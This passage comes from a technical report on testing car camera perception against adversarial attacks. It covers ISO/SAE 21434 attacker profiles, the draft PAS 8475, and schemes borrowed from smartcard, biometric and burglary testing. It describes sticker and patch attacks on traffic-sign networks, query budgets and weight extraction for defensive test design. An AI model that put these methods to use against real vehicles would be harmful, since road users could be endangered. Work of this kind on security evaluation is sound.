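In other cases the easier path will stay, either because no control within the item can remove it or because the manufacturer has accepted its risk. The harder attack then needs no separate test, but only if its consequences are the same. For example, a manufacturer may accept the risk that someone puts a bag over the camera of a parked car. It still needs to test a laser that blinds the camera while the car is travelling at 100 km/h, because the driver of the parked car has a chance to notice the bag before setting off.

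The same ordering applies to attacker profiles, but here the tester keeps the highest ones. A profile covers an attack if the attack requires no more than the profile's level on any factor. If one profile is at least as high as another on every factor, it covers every attack the other does, so a car that withstands all the attacks covered by the higher profile also withstands those covered by the lower one. For TAF 2, the tester can therefore drop every profile that could be raised one level on some factor without exceeding 19 points.

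A test against an attacker with more points for time, expertise, knowledge or equipment also covers attackers with fewer, because more points mean that the attacker has more of that resource. This doesn't always hold for the window of opportunity, where more points mean less access. For example, a passer-by with a difficult window gets 10 points and the owner gets 0, yet the owner can do more, so a test against the passer-by would not cover the owner.

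Applying dominance to all five factors would leave 75 profiles for TAF 2. Applying it separately within each of the four window levels leaves 84, of which 22 have unlimited access, 26 easy, 25 moderate and 11 difficult. A manufacturer that can justify a single window level for a threat scenario therefore has at most 26 profiles to consider.

Fixing the level of knowledge shortens the list again. Suppose the target is TAF 2, the window is moderate and the attacker has only public information. Nine profiles remain:

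| Time | Expertise | Equipment | Sum, including 4 for the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 month | Layman | Multiple bespoke | 17 |
| Up to 1 month | Proficient | Bespoke | 18 |
| Up to 1 month | Expert | Specialised | 18 |
| Up to 1 month | Multiple experts | Standard | 16 |
| Up to 1 week | Proficient | Multiple bespoke | 17 |
| Up to 1 week | Expert | Bespoke | 18 |
| Up to 1 week | Multiple experts | Specialised | 17 |
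| Up to 1 day | Expert | Multiple bespoke | 19 |
| Up to 1 day | Multiple experts | Bespoke | 19 |

Some of these attacker profiles probably don't match any real person, such as a layman who owns several made-to-order devices and works only from public information. Removing such profiles is reasonable, but the manufacturer can then claim only that every attack by the remaining attackers fails, not that every attack up to 19 points does.

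Testing one sophisticated attack per profile is not enough. A stronger profile covers a weaker one only if the tester explores the full range of attacks it allows, including the simplest. A team of experts may spend its month optimising a printed pattern and never try a strip of black tape, although tape was enough to make a Tesla misread a speed limit.

### What PAS 8475 adds, and when it will appear

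ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which will introduce TAF, is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional kind of standard. According to Wooderson, it is valid for three years, and ISO can extend it once for another three.

The specification is late. Krzeszewski's timeline put its publication in October 2025, and later forecasts moved the date to early 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, offers a draft dated July 2026, *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026). BSI's page for *AUE/32/1*, the British committee that follows this work, lists the specification at the approval stage, the last before publication. It also gives 25 November 2026 as the publication date of a companion report on cybersecurity verification and validation, ISO/SAE TR 8477.

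TAF will probably be optional for manufacturers in the finished PAS 8475. *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025), written by a co-chair of the project group, describes it as an informative annex. The requirements concern the cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs).

TAF describes how hard an attack should be, and the CAL describes how carefully that difficulty is checked. In a perception test, the TAF would limit what the attacker may use, while the CAL could influence how many kinds of attack the tester tries, how finely each one is varied and who checks the results. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) gives examples from the draft that include penetration testing and boundary value analysis, which means testing at the edges of the permitted range. For a sticker, that would mean trying the largest one the limits allow.

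The draft reduces the standard's four cybersecurity assurance levels to three: basic, intermediate and advanced. The company assigns a level to each cybersecurity goal, the requirements derived from the goal inherit it, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements. The level still depends on impact and attack vector, so classifying a roadside attack on a camera as "physical" could still result in too low a level.

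Krzeszewski mentions that companies could possibly remedy this by adding other stable factors, such as accessibility, exposure and operational environment. The draft allowed this as of December 2024, provided the company justified the additions. Such factors seem well suited to a camera that anyone at the roadside can shine a light at. His examples, however, concern the number of gateways between a control unit and the internet, not what a sensor detects.

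Neither scale defines what counts as proof that a design has reached its target. Breier and Hou propose a rule for hardware attacks under which a summary of an evaluation is sometimes enough, but in other cases the manufacturer must have test results from production-representative hardware that the TARA team can review. The stricter requirement applies to any attack with major or severe impact that extends beyond one unit or defeats a central security function. It also applies when someone has published an attack on a comparable component. Many attacks on cameras have been published, so applying the rule to cameras would usually require a test.

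### Who sets the target and who approves the profiles

The manufacturer is best placed to set the target, because it performs the TARA for the vehicle and decides which risks to reduce. It can then pass the target on to a supplier. In Lightman's example, a customer orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and specifies TAF 1 for the component's communication path, without revealing the architecture of the rest of the item. Two purposes of TAF are to spare the customer from sharing such detail and to let the supplier choose the controls.

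A TAF target alone doesn't give enough information for a perception test. A camera supplier who receives only "TAF 2" has 84 profiles to choose from and doesn't know whether the car has a second sensor that would catch the error. The customer would also have to send the attacker profiles and the pass criterion, which gives up some of the brevity that makes TAF attractive. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure components, asked a panel with Wooderson and Lightman what the barriers are to clarifying and implementing TAF ratings, and whether profiles for components would help.

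In the published descriptions of the draft, no one is assigned to approve attacker profiles. If the team that performs the TARA also declares the profiles, as Breier and Hou's method implies, that team can make the test easier to pass by choosing weak attackers. Someone outside the team should approve the profiles before testing begins, and any change after the first results should require a written reason.

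Wooderson's proposal for cybersecurity assessments could serve as a model. At CAL2, the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as the people who did the work. At CAL3, the assessor must also be independent of their department in management, resources and release authority. CAL1 requires no assessment, so if the scheme were borrowed unchanged, a manufacturer that labelled a sticker attack "physical" could end up at CAL1 and then choose its own attackers without any outside check.

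Carmakers could also agree on common attacker profiles. Wooderson suggests that organisations at each level of the supply chain could agree on how to apply the CALs, with separate profiles for vehicles, control units, software and chips. Those profiles describe engineering work, but the same arrangement would suit attacker profiles. A camera supplier with several customers could then test against one set of roadside attackers, and no single manufacturer could weaken that set to suit its own vehicle.

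## How do other test schemes turn attacker ratings into limits?

Test laboratories examine smartcards, face and fingerprint readers, and security doors against attackers with defined capabilities. Like ISO/SAE 21434, the rules for these tests start with an attacker's time, skill and tools. They then set limits that a laboratory can apply, which are a minimum score for smartcards, a list of artefacts with a permitted error rate for biometric readers, and a toolbox and a number of minutes for doors. The smartcard rules calculate scores in the way most similar to ISO/SAE 21434, but biometric tests are more like vehicle perception tests because both use physical objects, such as a paper mask or a sticker on a stop sign, to fool a sensor and the trained model behind it.

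### Smartcards: creating an attack and repeating it

The smartcard rules come from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a guide by European certification bodies with industry input. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) is the EU's version for its IT certification scheme, EUCC. ENISA has listed it as the applicable version since December 2025, and slides from GlobalPlatform (2026) still present it as the method for rating attacks.

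The document refines ISO/IEC 18045, the source of the five factors in ISO/SAE 21434, by rating each attack in two phases. Identification covers creating the attack and showing that it succeeds on the product, including building any test equipment. It ends with a script that describes the attack step by step. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another unit, and the evaluator assumes that a different person does this using the script. ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate these phases, as Breier and Hou point out, so an analyst has to decide whether its single rating describes the first attacker or someone repeating the attack.

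| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Access to the product | Under 10 samples 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
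| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |

The evaluator adds the points from both phases. A product gets the top grade, resistance to attackers with high attack potential, if every attack that works on it scores at least 31. A working attack that scores 25 to 30 lowers the grade to moderate, and one that scores 15 or less leaves the product with no rating.

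The sticker on the stop sign shows what the split does. Suppose an expert needs two months to develop a pattern from public information, and a layman later prints it and puts it up within a day. In the order of the table, identification scores 5 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 11 and exploitation 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 5. The sum of 16 just reaches "basic", the lowest grade. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the expert and the layman would get separate ratings, whereas the smartcard scale puts both in the same record. (The example is only an illustration, since nobody wrote the scale for road signs.)

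For a vehicle test, the separate identification and exploitation scores are more useful than their sum. An attack that scores 26 points for identification and 5 for exploitation totals 31, so a smartcard can earn the top grade even though a layman with the script could repeat the attack in a day with standard tools. ENISA adds the scores because the two phases together make up the complete attack. It reduces the effect by having certification bodies set a cut-off date for new types of attack, after which evaluators no longer award points for developing the technique. In a perception test, the identification score could be used to limit the tester's preparation, and the exploitation score to limit what happens at the roadside.

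The number of samples is a poor measure of access to a road. An attacker can buy and destroy dozens of smartcards, but someone with a projector at a junction is limited by time on site. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) suits roadside attacks better because it scores both phases and keeps window of opportunity as a factor. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) applies the same two-phase split to login software and notes that creating an attack for the first time generally takes most of the attacker's resources and skill.

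Smartcard manufacturers can also give evaluators "open samples", which a real attacker would not have. Evaluators can run their own test software on these samples or bypass countermeasures, so they find weak spots faster. They then score the attack twice, and normally the lower score counts. One score is for the attack as someone without the sample would have to do it. The other is for the attack as the evaluators did it, plus up to 9 points depending on how closely the manufacturer guards such samples.

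A carmaker could do the same by giving the tester the internal parameters of the perception network. The tester would find a working sticker much sooner and would then estimate how long an outsider who had only the car would need. ENISA also has evaluators consider "sibling products", products on the market that share features with the one under test but have fewer countermeasures. An older car with the same camera might be a sibling on which an attacker could practise.

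The laboratory can spend less time on an attack than the attacker would need. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip and considers it unlikely that an evaluator will spend more than three months attacking it. If the complete attack would take longer, the evaluator estimates the time. An attack of more than four months can receive extra points, but the estimate must rest on analysis or measurements. ENISA explicitly rules out intuition and lucky hits.

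### Biometrics: artefact levels and permitted error rates

A presentation attack puts something false in front of a biometric sensor, such as a printed face or a gelatine finger. The main test standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3 (*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3*, 2023), recommends repeated rounds of testing to find artefacts that work, but excludes vulnerability assessment from its scope. ISO/IEC 19989 covers the security evaluation of biometric systems, and its third part covers testing of presentation attack detection.

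Certification programmes and laboratories, not ISO/IEC 30107-3, sort attacks into levels of difficulty, although VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* reports that suppliers and tenders often attribute the levels to the standard. One set of levels is in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for passwordless login.

| Level | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Examples for faces | Examples for fingerprints |
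|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen | Printed image of a fingerprint |
| B | Under 7 days | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video on a screen | Gelatine or silicone cast |
| C | Over 7 days | Expert or experts | Specialised or bespoke | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face | Finger from an expensive 3D printer |

FIDO started with a research project's list of the five familiar factors plus a sixth, access to the victim's biometric features, which ranges from easy for a photo on social media to difficult for three-dimensional data of a face. FIDO then dropped knowledge and window of opportunity, because anyone can buy the device and practise on it, and did not separate identification from exploitation.

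Under FIDO's rule, an attack moves up to Level B or C as soon as one remaining factor reaches that level. If points were added instead, an analyst could offset expert skill with a short working time. FIDO's rule is cruder, but the laboratory can use it directly to see which artefacts belong together.

FIDO's laboratories test only Levels A and B. They select six "species" from Level A and eight from Level B. A species is all artefacts made by the same production method, such as gelatine fingers from one recipe. For each species, the laboratories make one artefact for each of 15 people and present each artefact ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species. The full test uses 210 artefacts and 2,100 attempts.

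For the biometric component of a login device, no species may succeed in more than 15% of attempts (22 of 150) at the lower certification levels or 7% (10 of 150) at the higher ones. For remote identity checks by face, the limits are 7% per species and 4% over all species (84 of 2,100).

These percentages are conventions, and FIDO has changed them several times. Its 2018 draft required less than 20% for most species and less than 50% for all of them. The 2020 version changed the limit to 7%, and the 2021 version introduced the 15% tier.

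The observed rate is also uncertain. Ten successes in 150 attempts is 6.7%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 11% even if every attempt is independent, and ten presentations of the same mask are hardly independent. FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to meet the limit for false acceptances without an attack, but for attacks it only counts successes.

iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from an American test laboratory, limits the attacker's preparation in money. At Level 1, an artefact species may cost up to $30, and at Level 2 up to $300. iBeta tests six species at Level 1 and allows no successful attacks; at Level 2 it tests five and allows 1%. A price limit is easier to check than a skill level, though it says little about an attack whose materials cost almost nothing and whose design took weeks.

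### FIDO's levels in ISO/SAE 21434 points

Converting FIDO's levels into the points of ISO/SAE 21434 shows how mild its tests would be for a car. The most demanding Level B attack combines up to a week, proficient skill, public information, an easy window of opportunity and specialised equipment:

1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9, which is high feasibility.

The conversion leaves out access to the victim's features, for which ISO/SAE 21434 has no factor. Passing a test of FIDO's depth would not show that a car meets even TAF 1, which covers attacks of up to 13 points.

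Testing Level C as well would cover an expert who works for up to a month with specialised equipment. That attacker scores 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 15, which is medium feasibility and within the range that TAF 2 covers. Manufacturers should therefore borrow FIDO's way of organising artefacts without assuming that its choice of levels suits a scenario in which people could die.

### Burglary tests: tools and minutes

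For doors and windows, the European standard EN 1627 defines six resistance classes, RC1 to RC6. EN 1630 describes the manual attack, and DIN's edition lists a compulsory tool set for each class. The cutting tools include a knife in RC1, an axe from RC4 and a large disc grinder in RC6, according to *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020) by ESSA, a European security association. Thermosash's *Summary Resistance Classes DIN EN 1627-1630* (2022) gives a resistance time of 3 minutes and a test time of 15 minutes for RC2, and 5 and 20 minutes for RC3. The lowest classes represent opportunists, whom BFH's *Testing services for burglary resistance* describes as having little time and avoiding noise. ESSA warns that laboratories usually break in several times faster than burglars, because they test regularly, study the drawings and get several tries. These times are therefore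 better for comparing doors than for predicting how long a burglary would take. The fixed tool sets also leave gaps, such as lock picking, which EN 1630 does not directly cover, according to its Estonian edition (EVS, 2021).

### What a vehicle test can borrow

Perception tests could use fixed classes of artefact, much as FIDO does. Black tape and signs from a home printer might form the lowest class, and patterns that a proficient attacker can optimise within a week might form the next. Two laboratories with the same list would then attack a car with similar objects, and a supplier would know what "Level B" means before signing a contract. As in the burglary tests, the scheme could also limit the minutes of active work at the roadside.

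FIDO's quality checks are worth copying too. A central secretariat approves the species and makes sure different laboratories produce roughly equivalent artefacts. Before the test, the laboratory checks that each artefact or batch is good enough, for example by trying it on a reader without attack detection. A vehicle tester could first try a sticker on a reference camera and network known to be vulnerable. Without this check, a badly printed sticker that would not work on any camera would count as evidence that the car is secure.

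FIDO also requires the vendor to keep the device's decision threshold fixed throughout testing, so the device is tested against attacks at the same setting it uses to recognise its rightful user. The same rule would stop a carmaker from making the car slow to react to pedestrians for the projector test and sensitive again for the emergency-braking test.

A numerical pass rate transfers as well, but FIDO's 7% does not. For remote face checks, FIDO allows at most five verification transactions, which gives an attacker with a 7% success rate per try a 30% chance of getting in. With the same rate at a junction, where every vulnerable car is another try, the chance of at least one misreading after 20 cars is

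1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

This assumes the tries are independent. Depending on the light, all or none of a group of identical cars may well misread the sign. That is a reason to set limits for each condition as well as for the average.

A low limit on an attack's success rate takes many runs to verify. If a car withstands the attack in all of 20 independent runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 14%. To show that it is below 5%, the car has to withstand the attack in 59 out of 59 runs.

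FIDO counts an attempt as a failed attack if the reader gets no usable image from the artefact. That is sensible for a phone, which stays locked, but the same rule would be dangerous on the road because a car may drive through a stop sign it fails to detect. Car testers must therefore decide in advance which missed detections count as successful attacks.

### Where the parallel with biometrics ends

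A car approaches a sign at different speeds, angles and distances, in sun, rain and darkness, whereas a fingerprint reader has a known place for the finger and a phone user holds the camera at roughly the same distance each time. If a tester replaced FIDO's 15 people with 15 signs and kept the other numbers, the 2,100 approaches would take 175 hours at five minutes each. Repeating them at three speeds in each of three lighting conditions would take 1,575 hours, without covering rain or a second lane. Testers will have to run most of these approaches in simulation, or first search for the conditions that favour the attack and use their track time on those.

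Biometric testers also have cooperative subjects, who let the laboratory photograph their faces or copy their fingerprints. An operator then holds each artefact in front of the sensor until the device accepts or rejects it, which should take no more than 30 seconds. The attacker at a junction does not control the car, which at 50 km/h covers the last 50 metres to the sign in 3.6 seconds. The pattern has to work in that time, as the distance changes. A sticker that fools a stationary camera in the laboratory may fail against a moving one, so a static test could overstate the danger.

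The list of artefacts is the hardest part to carry over. The list already changes in biometrics: FIDO added deepfake videos in 2023, and iBeta launched a third level in 2025, initially for faces (Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*). The first product passed that level in January 2026 (Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*). Testers can at least define a gelatine finger by how it is made. That is not enough to define an adversarial sticker, because two stickers printed on the same vinyl by the same printer can differ completely in effect if the attacker has optimised the pattern on one of them against a particular network.

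FIDO partly allows for this by requiring four of the eight Level B species to be tailored to the technology under test, but it also requires the laboratory to give the vendor the recipes well in advance. A car manufacturer that knew the exact patterns in advance could train the network to recognise them and pass the test without making the car any safer against new ones. The manufacturer should know the classes and their limits, but the tester should keep the patterns secret and spend part of the preparation time searching for new ones, as a smartcard evaluator would.

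## What can an attacker prepare with a given time, skill and knowledge?

An attacker does most of the work on a perception attack before reaching the road. Three of the five factors (elapsed time, specialist expertise and knowledge of the item) describe this work and together determine how good a sticker or projected image the tester may bring to the test. The example scales express them as calendar time, general competence and classes of document, which are harder for a laboratory to check than computing hours, trial drives and the files a tester has opened. The conversions below are illustrations, based where possible on what researchers needed to attack traffic-sign recognition.

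### How far does a week or a month go?

Elapsed time runs from the search for a vulnerability to the finished attack. How much work an attacker can do in a week depends on their computers and how they try out a pattern. A test budget could instead limit computing time, the number of queries (inputs shown to the target to see how it responds), and rounds of design, production and trial.

Computing is often the least demanding of these. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, logged the effort of attacking a traffic-sign network by tampering with half of its training images. They also counted 21 steps the attacker had to complete. On a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, training and attack together took about 17 minutes (1,037 seconds) and used 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. The network's accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. A sticker attack works differently, but a tester could keep the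 same kind of log.

Optimising a printable pattern takes longer. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) needed one to four minutes per image in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. At that rate, the roughly 1,500 candidates they evaluated would take 25 to 100 hours on one machine, which is less than a week. The limit should be expressed in hours on a named graphics processor, because an attacker who rents a hundred such processors can do several months of computing in a day.

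Queries can be a much tighter limit. Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020), in *GRAPHITE*, developed software that designs stickers for traffic signs automatically. It looks for a sticker that covers little of the sign and still fools the network from many viewpoints:

minimise over δ and M: λ · ‖M‖₀ − E_{t∼T}[F(t(x + M·δ)) = y_target]

x is the picture of the sign, the mask M marks the pixels that the sticker covers, and δ is the change in their colours. The first term is the number of covered pixels multiplied by a weight λ. The second is the share of simulated views t (other angles, distances and lighting) in which the network F returns the label the attacker wants. Feng and colleagues call this share transform-robustness.

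The attack is harder when the attacker sees only the network's final answer, without confidence scores. Feng and colleagues tested this case on all 1,806 pairs of true and false labels in a public collection of German traffic signs. On average, the pattern covered about 17% of the image, worked in 78% of the simulated views and took 126,000 queries to find. When the pattern didn't have to work across different views, an average of 566 queries was enough for 92% of the pairs.

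If the attacker can feed images straight into the network at 30 per second, 126,000 queries take 70 minutes. Driving past a sign and reading the dashboard takes about three minutes per query. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang et al., 2024) reports more than two hours of testing per vehicle for 14 signs with three passes each. At eight hours a day, 126,000 such queries would take more than two years. The 566 queries would take three and a half days, but the resulting pattern may fail as soon as the car moves. A query limit is therefore useful only if the budget also specifies how the attacker gets the answers.

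Morgulis and colleagues would have preferred to show their patterns to the real car's sign-recognition system on a television screen, but the system only worked while the car was moving. Instead, they designed the patterns on their own classifier, displayed them on the screen, and filmed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. They then ran the images through a second classifier. About 100 of the 1,500 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it had classified the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers picked a smaller set of these by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap.

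That was one round of design, production and trial, with most of the selection done indoors. The table shows how many such rounds would fit into each level of elapsed time. The calculation allows each round one working day for design and printing and one for driving, with 160 passes per driving day. It uses five working days a week and 20 working days a month.

| Elapsed time | Points | Computing on one graphics processor | Rounds | Drive-by passes |
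|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | 0 | 24 hours | 1, shortened | 80 |
| Up to 1 week | 1 | 168 hours | 2 | 320 |
| Up to 1 month | 4 | 720 hours | 10 | 1,600 |
| Up to 6 months | 17 | 4,320 hours | 60 | 9,600 |

An attacker can make more passes by placing several signs around a track, as Morgulis and colleagues did. Even so, nobody is likely to collect 126,000 answers from a moving car within six months. An attack that needs so many queries requires direct access to the network or to a similar substitute.

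The figures are upper limits because they don't include time for reading papers or repairing software. Two researchers who tried to reproduce GRAPHITE found that this work can take up much of a project.

### Repeating the GRAPHITE attack

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), then at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied how feasible it is to carry out a published attack. They chose GRAPHITE as the most advanced attack of its kind with sufficient documentation and code. They used the white-box version, in which the attacker has the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, and so does not need the 126,000 queries.

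Rebuilding the attack was laborious. The paper didn't describe every step precisely, and several settings, including the number of iterations and the step size, appeared only in the code, which had technical faults that Hamon and Junklewitz had to fix. They wrote their own version, ran it on two professional graphics cards, and compared the results for ten types of sign. The adversarial images were close to the originals, typically differing by 2 to 5 levels of pixel intensity on a scale of 256.

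They then measured how often the patterns worked in simulated conditions that the original attack had not been designed for.

| Simulated condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original attack, with the views used to design the pattern | 77.5% |
| Rebuilt attack, with the same kind of views | 75.4% |
| Rebuilt attack, image left unaltered | 68.4% |
| Rebuilt attack, with a different set of views | 55.0% |
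| Brighter image | 35% |
| Changed perspective | 23% |
| Changed perspective, brightness and saturation, with the patch slightly rotated and off-colour | 7% to 18% |

The first two rows show that the digital reproduction succeeded. The next two suggest that the attack was partly tuned to its own simulated views, since even the unaltered image was harder to attack than the altered ones. The last row comes closest to what happens on a road, where someone attaches an imperfect print slightly crooked and the camera sees it from the side.

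For the physical test, Hamon and Junklewitz printed patches on A4 paper with an office printer and attached them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory, as close as possible to the computed position. They then photographed the sign and gave the pictures to the network. The attack still worked fairly well when the lighting changed, but changes in angle or distance affected it strongly, and a small adjustment of the camera could determine whether the network misread the sign. The test was qualitative, so it gives no success rate to compare with the table.

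Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that people with expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, but limited time, could not set up a stable procedure for making robust patches even in a laboratory. Doing so on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge.

Feng and colleagues had reported much better results with stickers on real objects, including one attack that succeeded in 201 of 210 photographs. The two findings are compatible, because they photographed patterns made with the version of the attack that has no access to the weights, and they had developed the method themselves. People who have spent months on a method know which printer settings and patterns to avoid, and little of that knowledge gets into a paper.

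Hamon and Junklewitz didn't publish the hours they spent on the reproduction, so nobody can tell whether to rate their effort as a week, a month or six months. Someone with more patience might succeed where they failed, but their failure shows that a tester shouldn't treat an attack as ready for use just because a paper and a code repository exist.

They add that an attacker might achieve a similar effect by altering the sign at random. This simpler option makes the elaborate attack less likely, but it does not help the manufacturer, since the easiest attack path normally sets the rating for the whole threat scenario.

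### Using, adapting or inventing an attack

The expertise scale grades people by their general command of the technology. For a perception test, it is more practical to grade them by whether they can use a published attack as it stands, adapt it to a new target or invent a different one.

| Expertise | Points | What the tester may do |
|---|---|---|
| Layman | 0 | Print a finished pattern or follow simple instructions, such as where to put black tape |
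| Proficient | 3 | Run published code on new pictures of signs and change the documented settings |
| Expert | 6 | Repair or rewrite the code, train a substitute network, change what the optimisation aims for, or invent a method |
| Multiple experts | 8 | Combine separate fields, such as extracting the network from a control unit and then optimising a pattern against it |

Running published attack code may need more than a proficient attacker. GRAPHITE's code needed an expert to repair it, and Wang and colleagues also had to rebuild attacks whose code had not been released. Before assigning the 3 points for a proficient attacker, the tester should have someone install the software on a clean computer and check whether it works.

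Morgulis and colleagues adapted a published procedure for printing adversarial signs. They generated new simulated views at every optimisation step instead of using a fixed set, and favoured shades of grey so that the pattern could pass for wear or sun damage. Still, no single combination of settings worked best for every sign, and people had to choose among the results. This took expert skill, even though the type of attack already existed.

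The only level above expert on the expertise scale is for experts from several fields, so an expert who adapts an attack and one who invents it both score 6. The analyst has to show the difference under elapsed time, or adapting and inventing the attack will look equally easy.

Laboratories also have difficulty imitating less skilled attackers, because their staff are experts and can't forget what they know. For a proficient attacker profile, the manufacturer could fix the code version in advance and list the settings the tester may change. An auditor could then check the tester's log for any other changes, which is easier than judging whether an expert worked like a less skilled person.

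Attackers can also ask AI coding agents to find missing settings or repair faulty code. A manufacturer that claims an attack needs an expert should have a proficient person try it with such an agent before counting the extra expertise points.

### What counts as public knowledge about a neural network?

Attackers in the literature often know more than an outsider could easily find out. *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024), a work in progress, reviews 14 attacks on automated driving and examines whether each required the network's parameters, its outputs, direct control of its input, or an object in the physical world. An attacker with the parameters can calculate which change to the image does the most damage. If only the outputs are available, the attacker has to search by trial and error, which may require owning the target vehicle's recognition model, according to Marchiori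 and colleagues.

Marchiori and colleagues consider it realistic that the manufacturer keeps the architecture and parameters secret and that outsiders know little about the training data. An attacker can still build a substitute network and hope that a pattern designed for it also fools the real one. They point to earlier work in which simple changes to the image, made without a substitute network, often worked better.

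The four levels of knowledge in ISO/SAE 21434 refer to who has access to a document. The next table translates them into access to a neural network.

| Knowledge | Points | Equivalent for a camera's neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 0 | Papers, published code, open datasets and models, and the behaviour of a car that anyone can buy |
| Restricted | 3 | Specifications shared with suppliers, such as the input resolution, or an interface that gives confidence scores |
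| Confidential | 7 | The network's architecture and weights, and its training data |
| Strictly confidential | 11 | Settings known to a few people, such as the decision thresholds for one carmaker's version |

An attacker who buys a car of the same type can obtain the network's final outputs without any confidential documents. Morgulis and colleagues, for example, read the recognised speed limits from the car's CAN bus. These outputs, and anything the attacker can work out from them, should be classed as public knowledge. Confidence scores should not be if they are only available through a development interface.

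Weights can also be public, as with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the network openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the car in front. They altered that car's part of the image in recorded video. For cars within 20 metres, random noise changed the estimate by 0.30 metres on average. The simplest attack that used the network's weights produced an error of 18 metres, and the most effective one 34 metres.

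The comparison shows how much knowing the parameters can help an attacker, but the figures don't show what a printed patch would achieve. Chen and colleagues changed the pixels directly, so the attacks didn't have to survive a printer, the weather or a camera lens. The ranking of attacks also varied by task. On a different network that detects stop signs, the attack with the largest distance errors did less harm than random noise. Testers therefore still have reason to run the simple attacks when they have the parameters.

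For a closed system, 7 points for confidential weights may still overstate the difficulty of an attack. Breier and Hou treat knowledge as public unless there is evidence that the attacker needs controlled information and can't recover it from another unit of the same type. They cite a study in which researchers took about three days to extract a complete firmware image from a control unit by briefly disturbing its supply voltage. If a camera's firmware contains the network's weights in readable form, an attacker could obtain them in the same way.

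Suppose an expert with specialised equipment and unlimited access to a purchased car works for up to a month. If the weights count as confidential, the sum is

4 + 6 + 7 + 0 + 4 = 21, which is low feasibility.

If the expert can extract the weights within that month, the knowledge costs nothing extra and the sum is

4 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 14, which is medium.

The manufacturer can claim the 7 points only with evidence that the weights are protected against extraction, and an internal document marked "confidential" isn't enough to show that.

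### Why most academic attacks failed on commercial cars

An attacker without the target network's weights usually develops a pattern on a substitute network and relies on transfer, the tendency of a pattern made for one network to fool another. Wang and colleagues (NDSS 2025) tested this on the traffic-sign recognition of four commercial vehicles. Only 2 of 30 combinations of attack and target succeeded (6.67%), compared with 51.6% reported in the papers that introduced the attacks.

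One likely reason is what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization, a design in which the system remembers a detected sign until the car has passed it. Researchers who test a network on single images don't see this effect because each image counts separately.

Memorization makes it much harder to hide a sign. If an attack hides the sign in each video frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding it throughout n frames is pⁿ. With 100 frames, an attack that works in 99% of them has a chance of

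0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and one that works in 95% has a chance of about 0.6%. For an attacker who wants the car to report a sign that isn't there, memorization helps. If a false detection occurs in just 1% of frames, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real frames are not independent, because each looks much like the next. A system may also require several detections before it reports anything. Even so, success rates from single images overstate the danger of hidden signs and may understate the danger of false ones.

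The 40% that Morgulis and colleagues achieved in 2019 and the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues found measure different things. Morgulis and colleagues tested a single car and counted only signs that had already passed their indoor selection. They altered speed-limit signs to make the car read another number, and didn't try to hide the changes. They also counted a freeze of the recognition system for about a minute as a success. Wang and colleagues tested how well existing attacks carry over to several cars. An attacker who wants to fool one particular car model can keep selecting patterns, as Morgulis and colleagues did, and needs only one that works.

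The rounds of trial in a test budget should therefore take place on the actual vehicle. A tester who optimises patterns on a substitute network and tries each one once will probably find that the car resists nearly all of them. That would be little evidence of how the car would fare against an attacker with a month and a purchased car, who could learn from the failures and try again ten times. The manufacturer also shouldn't assume that an attack published for an academic network will work on its car, because such attacks failed in most of the combinations that Wang and colleagues tried.

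### First attacker and follower

An attacker who repeats a published attack needs less effort than the one who developed it. Breier and Hou calculated how much this changes the ratings of four hardware attacks, each with unlimited access to the component.

| Hardware attack | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data through an open debug interface | 4 (high) | 3 (high) |
| Disturbing the supply voltage to bypass an access check | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) |
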